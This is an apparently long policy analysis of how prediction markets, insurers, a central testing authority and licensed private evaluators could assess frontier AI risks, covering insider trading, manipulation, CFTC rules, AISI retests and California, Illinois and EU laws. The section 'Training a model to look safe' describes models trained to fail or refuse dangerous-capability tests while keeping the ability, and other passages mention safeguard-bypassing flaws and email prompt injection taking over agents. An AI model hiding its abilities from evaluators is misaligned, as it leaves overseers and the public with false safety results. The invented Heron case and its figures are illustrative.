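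A second provision, known as the "Eddie Murphy rule" after the film *Trading Places*, forbids trading on information taken from the American federal government. It would cover staff who test models for a federal agency, and people who trade on their tips. It would not cover the findings of AISI, which is British, but an AISI employee who traded on them would probably breach a duty to her employer.

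Insider trading law is harder to apply to the developer itself. Under the reasoning in the Santos case, a company that bet on its own release date would be using its own information, so it would not be guilty of misappropriation. It would still break the law if it made misleading statements to move the price.

None of the four cases involved an AI agent. A person who tells an agent to trade on stolen information still breaks Rule 180.1. But suppose a company gives an agent access to both its confidential files and a trading account, and the agent uses the files to trade without being told to. The rule applies to persons, so prosecutors would probably have to show that whoever set up the agent was at least reckless. Giving it both kinds of access might count as reckless, but no court has decided the question.

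Defendants have also challenged the CFTC's authority. The Google engineer lives in Switzerland and argues that he traded outside the United States. The government replies that Google is American and says it can show that some of his counterparties were in the United States, even though Polymarket was supposed to block American users. Defendants may also argue that a contract is not a swap unless the event could have economic consequences. That argument might help someone who bet on a list of popular searches, but a major AI release plainly has commercial consequences.

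### Identity checks and their cost

Kalshi's rules forbid more trading than the law does. According to Legal 500, Kalshi bars anyone who has access to important unpublished information about an event, or who can influence its outcome, from trading on it, even if trading would not breach a duty. This would exclude a developer, its employees and its contracted evaluators.

A ban works only if the exchange knows who its customers are. Kalshi's staff compare traders' names with lists of campaign employees and search social media and employment records, according to ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026). The company opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and passed that total in the first three months of 2026. Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, argues that open trading exposes cheats. He said about 100 people complained within minutes when Santos traded, according to The Block's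 *'You're committing crime in broad daylight'* (2026). But Santos is famous and was betting on himself, and an unknown engineer who bought a few hundred contracts on a test score would attract much less attention.

Campaign staff appear in public records, but to identify the people who know about an unreleased model, an exchange would need regularly updated lists from the developer, its contractors and its evaluators. Many customers also come through brokers, who check identities themselves. The CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, acknowledged this gap in Asianet Newsable's *CFTC Chairman Michael Selig Talks About Catching Political Figures*, and said that the agency often catches political figures only after they have tried to trade.

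Even a perfectly enforced ban on insider trading removes the best-informed traders and leaves a price based mostly on public information. The public loses little when the question is when a model will appear, but outsiders may know almost nothing about whether a model can help build a weapon until the developer publishes its results. Identity checks would also discourage outside specialists who do not want their employers to know that they bet.

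### Moving the price to mislead

A manipulator is willing to lose money on a trade because she gains more from misleading whoever acts on the price. Suppose an authority will hold back Model X if the Yes price of a contract on a dangerous ability is above 10 cents. Informed traders put the probability at 30%, and b is again $1,000. An ally of the developer buys No contracts until the Yes price falls from 30 cents to 5 cents.

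The manipulator pays $1,792 and expects to lose $324. Anyone who buys Yes contracts until the price is back at 30 cents risks $305 and expects to gain the same $324. Her expected loss therefore rewards traders for reversing the price change, and if they do so every day, she must pay again every day to keep the price down.

This protection depends on other people knowing roughly what the right price is, having money to trade, and believing that the contract will settle correctly. They must also recognise the trade as manipulation, so tolerating insiders makes a market easier to manipulate. Where insiders often trade, a sudden fall to 5 cents might mean that an employee has seen a reassuring test result. If traders think that explanation and manipulation are equally likely, their best estimate is 17.5%, halfway between 5% and 30%, so they will correct only half of the distortion. The authority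 will still see a price above its limit, but if the limit had been 20 cents, the manipulation would have worked.

The manipulator's expected loss is also tiny compared with what a developer could gain from an earlier release. To raise that loss to $1 million, the sponsor would need to set b to about $3.1 million, and could then lose up to $2.1 million if the market opened at 50 cents.

Laboratory experiments have produced mixed results. In *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market* (2006), Hanson, Oprea and Porter paid some traders extra for pushing the price in one direction. Prices stayed about as accurate as before because the other traders adjusted the prices at which they were willing to trade. In a later theoretical paper, *A Manipulator Can Aid Information Production* (2009), Hanson and Oprea argued that a manipulator could make prices more accurate, since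 the manipulator's losses give others a reason to find better information.

Deck, Lin and Porter's *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (2013) is less reassuring. In their experiment, well-funded manipulators who cared only about the price could destroy its value as a forecast and mislead people who relied on it. A developer with a billion-dollar launch at stake seems closer to these manipulators than to those in the 2006 experiment, who had a milder incentive.

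In *How Manipulable Are Prediction Markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) tried to move prices by trading in 817 markets on Manifold, a play-money site. The effect on prices had partly faded after 60 days but was still detectable. Markets with more traders, more trading and an outside source of probabilities resisted manipulation better. Markets on a single AI model's abilities are likely to be weak on all three counts. Traders might correct prices faster if real money were at stake.

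An exchange can limit how much each trader may hold. In the example, a limit of $100 per person would force the manipulator to use 18 accounts, while four honest traders could restore the price. The limit no longer favors honest traders when a manipulator pushes a low price up, because she then needs less money than the people who correct her. Without identity checks, one person can also open many accounts, as somebody may have done before OpenAI's browser launch. A $100 limit would also prevent an evaluator from recovering the cost of a $50,000 test through trading.

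The authority could also act on the average price over a month, so that a manipulator would have to keep the price down for that whole time. But the authority would then react more slowly to genuine news.

### Changing the outcome

Some people can profit by making their own bets come true. A manager who holds No on "Model X appears by 30 June" can delay a launch planned for that day. Someone who holds Yes on a contract about a serious AI incident could stage one, for example by using an AI model to attack a company.

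Some contracts have outcomes that one person or group can decide. Legal 500 calls this a structural risk, to distinguish it from the misuse of information. In The Block's *Kalshi's Quintenz says insider trading is 'just easier to see'* (2026), former CFTC commissioner Dan Berkovitz gave the example of contracts on whether a speaker will say a particular word. The speaker can decide who wins. A developer has the same power over contracts on its release dates, and a tester may have it over contracts on a score. METR, for instance, published three different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a contract had depended on which one METR chose as its main figure, the people choosing could have decided who was paid.

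The temptation to do this depends on the money available, and a subsidy large enough to pay for serious research is also large enough to reward sabotage. Suppose a subsidised contract on a serious incident trades at 5 cents. If the liquidity parameter b is $1,000, someone who buys until the price reaches 95 cents and then stages the incident gains about $2,900, a small sum to risk prison for. If b is $260,000, the amount needed for a trader to recover the cost of a $50,000 test, she gains about $766,000.

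American exchanges may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation", but they certify this themselves. Brian Quintenz, another former commissioner, who now sits on Kalshi's board, called this a judgement call and said the CFTC should explain how it applies the standard.

Kalshi bans people who can influence an outcome from trading on it, which deals with the manager but not with a stranger who stages an attack. An exchange could offer contracts that no single person can decide, such as one on the total number of serious incidents across the industry in a year. These contracts are safer, but their prices give little information about any one model. Low position limits would also reduce the temptation to manipulate outcomes, but with the drawback for evaluators already described.

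### Training a model to look safe

A developer can also influence how a contract settles by changing the model. Laboratories already tune models to win votes on public leaderboards. When a contract concerns a dangerous capability, the developer wants a low score, so it could train the model to refuse or fail the tasks in the settlement test while leaving the underlying ability intact.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and a test would miss that ability 10% of the time. A contract that pays $1 if the test finds the ability is worth about 27 cents. If the developer then trains the model so that the test misses the ability 90% of the time, the contract is worth 3 cents, although the danger has not changed. If the test finds nothing, the probability that the model has the ability is still about 28%.

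Nobody can profit by correcting this price, because the contract pays on the test result. Even a trader who knows exactly what the developer did would value the contract at 3 cents. A ban on insider trading would make no difference, because the developer doesn't need to trade. The developer may not have intended to deceive anyone, since ordinary safety training can teach a model to refuse test questions without removing what it knows.

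One remedy for manipulation is to keep the test secret and choose its tasks after trading closes. But traders would then know less about what they were betting on and could not easily check the result, and the staff who wrote the test would become insiders. A tester could also try to recover hidden abilities by training the model further on the dangerous task, but this needs the developer's cooperation, which AISI has often had to work without.

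Another contract could pay out if anyone demonstrates the ability within a year, regardless of the first test's result. This would reward people for finding abilities the developer had hidden. But it would also tie up traders' money for longer and, if the demonstration were public, show criminals how to do the same.

### When the price itself is dangerous

A price can reveal that something exists without revealing what it is. Suppose a contract pays out if a widely used model has a flaw that lets people get past its safeguards against helping with biological weapons. If the price jumps from 3 cents to 90 cents, an attacker learns that searching for the flaw is worth the effort.

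At the search costs in the earlier bounty example, an attacker spends about $667,000 on average for each success when the chance that a flaw exists is 3%, but about $22,000 when the chance is 90%. The developer also learns to look for the flaw, but the person who found it could have told the developer privately.

The same problem affects contracts on abilities. A high price on "Model X can break into a hospital network without help" would help attackers identify Model X as a useful tool. A market with many detailed contracts would be worse, because the prices would show which steps of an attack the model could perform and which still needed a human expert. A sponsor should be as careful in choosing its questions as AISI is in withholding its most sensitive methods.

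An operator could delay publishing the price until the developer has fixed the weakness, or for a set period such as three months, while officials see the current price. At the pace AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of hacking task that the best models can complete grows by more than half in three months, so a price published that late would be badly outdated. Some abilities, unlike software flaws, have no fix that would make publication safe.

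Delaying the publication of prices also works only if few people can trade. An automated market maker quotes its current price to every trader, so anyone with an account would see it. The operator would have to admit only vetted traders who promised to keep the price secret, or collect sealed bets and reveal nothing until later.

A closed market could also solve some of the insider problem. Misappropriation is a breach of duty to the source of the information, so a developer could presumably permit its staff to trade in one. An employee who had seen a worrying test result could then bet on it without breaking her agreement, and the authority would know who she was.

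But a closed market loses much of what makes a market useful. Few people evaluate advanced models independently, so a manipulator would face little opposition, and many of the other traders would depend on developers for work. The operator would also have to decide whom to trust, even though markets are supposed to help sponsors who do not know who has the answer. An authority with 20 vetted specialists might do as well by asking each for a probability and scoring the answers afterwards.

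### Betting on disasters

Many people object to any market in which someone profits when others die. The best-known example is the Policy Analysis Market, which the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, planned in 2003. Traders would have bet on political, economic and military developments in eight Middle Eastern countries. Sample contracts on the project's website included bets on the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and the overthrow of Jordan's king. On 28 July, two senators, Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan, denounced the plan as a way to bet on terrorism. The Pentagon cancelled it the next day, before anyone had made a trade.

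Robin Hanson, who had worked on the project, defended it in *The Policy Analysis Market* (2007). He argued that critics had misunderstood a market mainly concerned with broader trends, and that the stakes were too small to tempt a terrorist. Small stakes do answer the worry that a market would pay people to cause disasters, but a subsidy large enough to fund AI research would weaken that answer. They do not answer the moral objection to profiting from disaster. A catastrophe bond also pays out after a disaster, but the money goes to someone who needs it and the investors lose, whereas the buyer of a Yes contract may collect without having lost anything.

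The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) explains that in 2010 the US Congress let the CFTC block event contracts involving unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war or gaming if it finds them contrary to the public interest. A 2011 CFTC rule banned all contracts in these categories on paper, but in practice the agency still judged them case by case.

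On 4 December 2026 the CFTC approved a rule that replaces the outright ban with a review of each contract. According to EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026), when an exchange lists a contract on its own authority, the review must begin within 10 days of listing. The exchange receives the CFTC's written concerns by day 15 and can offer changes. If the CFTC issues no final order by day 90, the contract may stay listed. The CFTC expects to block the overwhelming majority of contracts that settle directly on terrorism, assassination or war.

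The rule takes effect 60 days after official publication. It has no separate category for AI, so its effect on AI contracts depends on the event that settles them. The contracts below are illustrative, and the last column is an inference from the rule.

| Contract | Listed activity involved | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Model X scores at least 80% on a published test | None | The exchange can list it without this review |
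| An accidental AI failure closes 20 hospitals for a day | Probably none | Probably the same |
| Criminals use AI to steal $1 billion from banks in 2027 | Unlawful activity | The CFTC may review and block it |
| Terrorists use an AI model to make a biological weapon | Terrorism | The CFTC will almost certainly block it |

The proposed version of the rule, from June 2026, was more tolerant of contracts on crime rates over a wide area and a long period. A contract on the yearly total of AI-assisted fraud might therefore be allowed even though one on a single theft would not be. During a review, the CFTC would weigh how useful the price is against the risks of manipulation, unclear settlement and misuse of confidential information.

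Critics quoted in DeFi Rate's *CFTC’s Prediction Markets Rule Draws Scrutiny Over Public Interest Gaps* object that an exchange could list a contract on war or terrorism and open trading before the CFTC acts. In a precedent from January 2025, an exchange refused the CFTC's request to suspend trading in two sports contracts during a review. As of June 2026, the agency had not begun any such review under its current leadership.

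The limits mainly affect contracts on deliberate harm, including some of the worst things people could do with AI. American investors can take on terrorism risk through a catastrophe bond like the one AXA XL obtained in 2026, but an American exchange will probably not be able to offer ordinary traders a contract on the same event. Mansour argues that American restrictions would push prediction markets offshore, where the CFTC has less power to stop insiders and manipulators. He runs an American exchange and has an interest in lighter rules, but the soldier and the Google engineer both allegedly placed their bets on Polymarket when it was supposed to be closed to Americans.

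## Markets and a central testing authority compared

American exchanges will probably not list contracts on terrorist use of AI, so a government worried about it will have to test models itself or pay someone else to. On many other questions it could use official tests, market prices or both. The table compares the two approaches on seven points. "Markets" covers insurers and bond investors as well as traders, and "capture" means that the industry gains control over the people meant to judge it.

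| Point | Which does better | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of updating | Markets, once the news is public | A price can change with every trade, while official tests take days or weeks |
| Access to models and secrets | The authority | Developers give testers versions that the public never sees |
| Legal power to compel or stop | The authority, if a law grants it | Traders and insurers cannot order a developer to do anything |
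| Incentive to be right | Markets, if someone can settle the question | Traders lose money for mistakes, and officials usually don't |
| Exposure to capture | Neither | Developers can lobby an authority or push the price in a thin market |
| Rare and very large harms | The authority, narrowly | Traders can't collect on the worst outcomes, and insurers won't cover them |
| Cost and who pays | The authority for one known question, markets for scattered knowledge | A market subsidy can cost more than the test it pays for |

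Buyers marked down the World Bank's pandemic bonds in 2020 about six weeks before the official calculation that made the bonds pay. AISI's fastest tests take a few days, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. But bond traders could get the information they needed from newspapers, while a price can't reflect a model's new hacking ability until somebody has tried the model on a hard target. Few people bet on such questions, and Polymarket's contracts on Arena scores drew only $38 of trading on one day.

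A central testing authority has better access to developers' models than market participants do, but its advantage is limited. Developers give AISI some models before release, while most other outside assessors work from public information and public products, according to Brundage and colleagues. They describe four levels of assurance for audits. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest they could rule out any serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues put the best current practice at the first level and consider the top two not yet feasible. Traders who know a developer's secrets usually learned them at work, and the law forbids them to trade on those secrets. An insurer can ask for evidence, but often from a customer that rents the model and knows little about how the developer made it.

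A public testing authority does not automatically have legal power. AISI, for example, depends on voluntary agreements and can't block a release. An insurer can refuse cover, but a developer can ignore the refusal unless a law or a customer requires insurance. The European Commission has much stronger powers than either.

The value of putting money at risk depends on what evaluators would do without it. In the replication markets, researchers who only answered a survey predicted results almost as well as the market prices, except in the most recent set of studies. Those researchers had no obvious reason to lie, whereas Gujarat's auditors did, and the auditors became far more honest under the reformed system. Tax-funded testers are more like the surveyed researchers, so putting money at risk might improve their findings only a little. It would probably matter more for evaluators whose clients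 choose and pay them.

A central testing authority is vulnerable to capture because it needs developers' cooperation and answers to politicians. The White House reportedly asked American developers to keep new models from British testers, which shows how quickly access can become political. A thin market is no safer, because a trader willing to lose money can move its price. In the earlier example, someone could push the price from 30 cents to 5 cents at an expected loss of $324.

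Private pricing of the largest harms has had one success, in nuclear power, where insurers estimated the frequency of serious reactor incidents far better than an American government report did. However, insurers probably won't sell a frontier developer more than $500 million of cover, so they have little reason to study harm beyond that amount. A central authority can test for a dangerous ability before anyone has used it. Nobody has yet shown that such tests predict disasters, so the authority has only a narrow advantage for harms of this size.

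Taxpayers usually pay for official testing, and even supervising private evaluators is expensive. California's Government Operations Agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year on enrolling AI auditors and taking complaints about them, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025), which assessed an early version of the bill. None of that money would pay for testing models. Markets move the cost to sponsors, investors and insurance customers. A sponsor might have to risk about $180,000 to attract one evaluator who must spend $50,000 on a test, so an authority that knows what it wants to test should test it directly. A market is better value when many people each already have a little relevant information that nobody has collected.

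### One model over six months

Suppose a developer releases a model called Heron. (Heron and its figures are invented.) An authority tests it ten times on a simulated network. Traders can buy a contract that pays $1 if the authority reports by 31 August that Heron, with or without added tools, has completed the attack. An insurer covers a retailer whose customer service agent runs on Heron, for the $14,900 premium calculated earlier.

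| Date and event | True chance that one attempt succeeds | Latest official result | Contract price | Retailer's premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March: release | 5% | 0 of 10 | 13 cents | $14,900 |
| 13 April: outsiders publish a tool that lets Heron run hacking software | 25% | 0 of 10, from March | 31 cents | $14,900 |
| 18 May: a researcher finds that a hidden instruction in an email can take over agents built on Heron | 25% | 0 of 10, from March | 31 cents | $14,900, but about $25,000 for a new customer |
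| 22 June: criminals use Heron and the tool to break into a manufacturer's network, and the authority announces a retest | 25% | 0 of 10, from March | 94 cents | $14,900 |
| 13 July: the authority finishes the retest | 25% | 3 of 10, with the tool | Contract pays $1 | $14,900 |
| 17 August: the developer releases Heron 2 | 60% | 3 of 10, for the old version | No contract left | $14,900, for the old version only |

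The authority reported its March result honestly, and a model that succeeds 5% of the time will still fail ten attempts in a row about 60% of the time. The result became badly misleading on 13 April, when the tool was released for anyone to download, but the authority did not update it for three months. A retest on the release date would have had a 94% chance of recording at least one success, ten weeks before the break-in.

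The price moved in April but was misleading, even if traders judged Heron perfectly, because the contract would pay only if the authority retested the model. If traders saw a one-in-three chance of a retest, they would value the contract at one third of 94 cents, or about 31 cents, and a newspaper might report a 31% chance that Heron could complete the attack. When the authority announced its retest in June, the price jumped to 94 cents although the traders' opinion of Heron had not changed.

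The insurer priced the risk of a leak, which the email flaw doubled for the retailer. It charged new customers more, but the retailer's own premium stayed the same until its renewal the following March. The official result and the contract price did not need to change in May, because the flaw did not make Heron better at hacking. In August the retailer's policy named the old version, so switching to Heron 2 might have left the retailer without cover. The authority needed another two weeks to test Heron 2, and by then the old contract had paid out, so traders no longer had a contract to price.

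### What a real retest caught

A testing authority can learn more about a model by repeating its tests. In AISI's tests, Claude Mythos Preview completed the 32-step network attack The Last Ones in three of ten attempts in April 2026, and a newer version completed it in six of ten in May. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still do at least that much better about 13% of the time, so this comparison alone is weak evidence of progress.

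The newer version's success on Cooling Tower, which no earlier model had solved, is stronger evidence. Without the retest, AISI's April finding that Mythos Preview could not complete it would have remained the official result for a model with the same name. AISI could discover this because it had access to the newer version and a standard task to repeat. The number of attempts also mattered. If the April version's true success rate on The Last Ones was 30%, there was a 70% chance that a single attempt would fail and AISI would not learn that the model could complete it.

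### Combining official tests with prices

Tomei and colleagues favour market methods but do not claim that market forces alone can protect the public. An authority could use its own tests to settle market contracts, which would bear more directly on safety than contracts on the Arena rankings. It would have to bar its staff from trading and write the contracts carefully. A contract that paid out if Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in at least half its attempts would have settled as No in April and Yes in May. A model with a true success rate of 45%, the average of the two results, would meet that threshold about half the time, so traders would mostly be betting on luck. A contract that paid ten cents for each completed attempt would have paid 30 cents in April and 60 cents in May.

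The authority could also fix the problem with the Heron contract by choosing some retests by lottery and refunding all bets if there is no retest. The price would then reflect what a retest would find, and would rise from 40 cents in March to 94 cents in April.

Prices could in turn help an authority decide what to retest. If it follows 20 models and can retest five a month, it might choose the four whose prices have risen most and one at random. A trader who discovers a new danger would then have a reason to draw attention to it. Suppose the Heron market used an LMSR with b at $1,000, and a price of 30 cents triggered a retest. A trader who knew about the tool could spend $217 to push the price from 13 cents to 30 cents, and would expect to make about $770.

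A rival developer could spend the same $217 to make the authority waste $50,000 on a retest, and Heron's developer could try to hold the price down. The authority should therefore treat a rising price as a reason to investigate, without promising to act on it, and should never cancel a planned test because a price is low. It should also compare the market with simpler rules. Retesting every three months would have caught Heron's new ability on 2 June, about three weeks before the break-in. Retesting whenever someone published a major new tool would have caught it in April. The market would add useful information only when traders noticed a change that the authority's staff had missed.

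A government can also gain some influence over developers through its own spending, even if it has no power to ban a model. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI systems, with the strictest requirements for uses such as health and defence.

### Licensing competing private evaluators

A government could license private evaluators and judge them by their results, instead of choosing between official testing and private evaluation. Hadfield and Clark propose this system in *Regulatory Markets* (2026), having first described it in 2019. Gillian Hadfield is at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works for Anthropic, which would have to buy the evaluators' services.

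They argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, while companies and industry standards bodies lack the democratic authority to decide how much risk the public should accept. Governments would therefore set the goals, and competing firms, called private regulators, would work out how to achieve them. Hadfield and Clark apply the idea to the danger that someone will use an AI model to make a biological weapon:

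1. The government announces a date by which every developer of a leading model must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company.
2. A group of experts sets the standard for a licence. A company's work must justify high confidence that a model would not help terrorists and other non-state groups make certain dangerous toxins, even if they used the best known methods of attack.
3. Companies apply with their proposed methods, and the experts license several of them.
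4. Each developer chooses a licensed company, pays it and can later switch to another.
5. The experts keep checking the companies' methods and performance, and can suspend or revoke a licence. Over time they replace the general standard with more specific requirements.

Private regulators should compete on cost and convenience rather than quality, because all of them must meet the government's standard. Hadfield and Clark expect this competition to draw investment into better ways of testing. They think government employees have too little incentive to invent such methods, and that developers' own safety teams work towards company goals.

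The system works best when a government can measure the harm it wants to prevent. In another of their examples, private regulators oversee self-driving cars, and the government tracks the accident rate among each regulator's clients. If one regulator's clients have 200 accidents a year and a similar group has 100, the government will notice. But if a careless regulator raised the yearly chance of a biological attack from 0.1% to 0.2%, the government would wait 500 years on average for an attack that revealed the problem. It would have to judge the regulator by retesting models the regulator had passed, so it would still need its own expert testers.

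Licences could also spare developers from repeating similar tests in every country. In an example about facial recognition, seven private regulators use three methods, such as checking training data or testing samples of the system's results. Each country licenses only regulators whose methods it trusts, and a company picks one or two whose licences cover the countries where it wants to sell. For leading AI models, governments would have to let evaluators based abroad examine sensitive systems, which may be difficult after the American request to keep models from British testers.

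### Lenient evaluators and too few buyers

A private regulator that depends on AI companies for its income might win customers by being lenient. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge this risk but argue that the government would check results and could revoke licences, and that competitors would have a reason to expose a firm that cheated. They add that the government would have fewer organisations to watch, perhaps five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies.

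The threat to revoke a licence works somewhat like an evaluator's deposit, because a firm that loses its licence loses the profit from all its clients. Suppose a private regulator has n equally profitable clients, and one of them will leave unless the firm passes an unsafe model. Passing the model saves 1/n of the firm's profit. If q is the chance that the government discovers this and revokes the licence, the firm risks losing all its profit with probability q. Honesty pays at least as well when

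q ≥ 1/n.

A firm with 20 such clients will be honest if the chance of discovery is at least 5%, and a firm with five will be honest if it is at least 20%. A firm with only one client has no more to lose by cheating than by being honest, so the threat deters it only if discovery is certain.

This matters because few companies build the most advanced models. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that two or three developers could not support a competitive market of private regulators. They suggest limiting each regulator's market share and making it easier for clients to switch regulators, and they expect a global market to support more regulators. But a limit on market share also reduces n. If five developers each hired a different firm, revoking a licence would add almost nothing to the punishment of losing a client. The government would also have just as many organisations to watch, because it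 would be watching five regulators instead of five developers.

One way to discourage leniency would be to license firms that also test AI for banks, hospitals or carmakers, and to cancel all of a firm's licences if it falsely passed a dangerous model, so that it had much more to lose. Random assignment of evaluators, as in Gujarat, would protect better against leniency, but it would remove the competition for clients that Hadfield and Clark want.

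Governments may also fail to supervise private regulators. Hadfield and Clark point to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which faced neither formal government oversight nor liability for their errors. They also cite the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner. The US Federal Aviation Administration had let Boeing do much of its own safety certification, and government inspectors had repeatedly reported before the crashes that the agency's oversight was inadequate. Fees from developers could cover part of the cost of regulation, but the government would still need its own budget and technical staff. Hadfield and Clark concede that their system cannot make up for a government's unwillingness to regulate. Politicians could also go the other way and react to a disaster by taking detailed decisions away from private regulators.

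Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of public companies. It could revoke an AI auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. They also recommend standard contracts to stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor.

### How far the law has gone

California has adopted part of this approach. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The law requires the state's Government Operations Agency to write rules by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organisations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). It does not require any developer to hire one. A developer that does can pay the market rate, but the fee can't depend on the result. In a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, a court can consider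 an audit that followed the relevant standards, but the audit does not decide the case. This gives developers some reason to buy an audit, and perhaps to look for a lenient auditor.

A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public register of auditors by January 2029, and unregistered people may not sell or conduct audits of compliance with state AI rules after that. Auditors can't negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register or refer the case to the state's attorney general.

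Neither law requires a developer to undergo an audit. *SB 813* (2026), a July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reports that several earlier California bills would have required one, but their authors removed the requirement or the bills failed to become law. The analysis quotes business groups that called the AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent" and wanted certified auditors who would face consequences for misconduct. It concludes that the main obstacle was the lack of rules for who could audit, by what standards, and how auditors would be held to account. The new laws begin to supply those rules.

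Illinois legislators went further in SB 315, which the committee also describes. Large-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor would have access to all the material it reasonably needed and would report whether the developer had complied with the law, including the requirement to follow its own published safety plan. State officials could read the full report, and the public would get a summary. The legislature had passed the bill by the end of May 2026, and the governor had indicated he would sign it. Checking compliance in this way is different from testing what a model can do.

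A draft federal bill from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, comes closer to Hadfield and Clark's proposal. It would let a federal centre license private verification organisations and require large developers to hire one twice a year. The centre would also test AI systems itself.

The European Union has given a central body more power. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which include large language models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask for access to the source code. It can also ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can evaluate a model when documents don't settle whether the developer has complied,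 or to investigate a serious risk, especially after a warning from the Act's panel of scientific experts. It doesn't have to test every model on a schedule.

| Law or proposal | Who must undergo assessment | Who chooses the evaluator | Evaluator's money at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Nobody | The developer | No deposit, but it can lose its designation |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody | The company that wants the audit | No deposit, but it can lose its registration |
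| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with over $500 million in revenue, every year | The developer | None described by the Assembly committee |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Large developers, twice a year | The developer, from a licensed list | No deposit described, but it can lose its licence |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models, when the Commission decides | The Commission | None, because the fines apply to developers |

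Most of these schemes give evaluators something to lose, because an evaluator that loses its designation, registration or licence also loses future income. By the earlier calculation, that threat is weakest for a firm with one large client. Without a new law, California's agency could probably also ask applicants to post a deposit or carry insurance against false findings. SB 813 lists the minimum factors the agency must consider, including whether financial relationships affect an organisation's judgement, and does not appear to rule out others.
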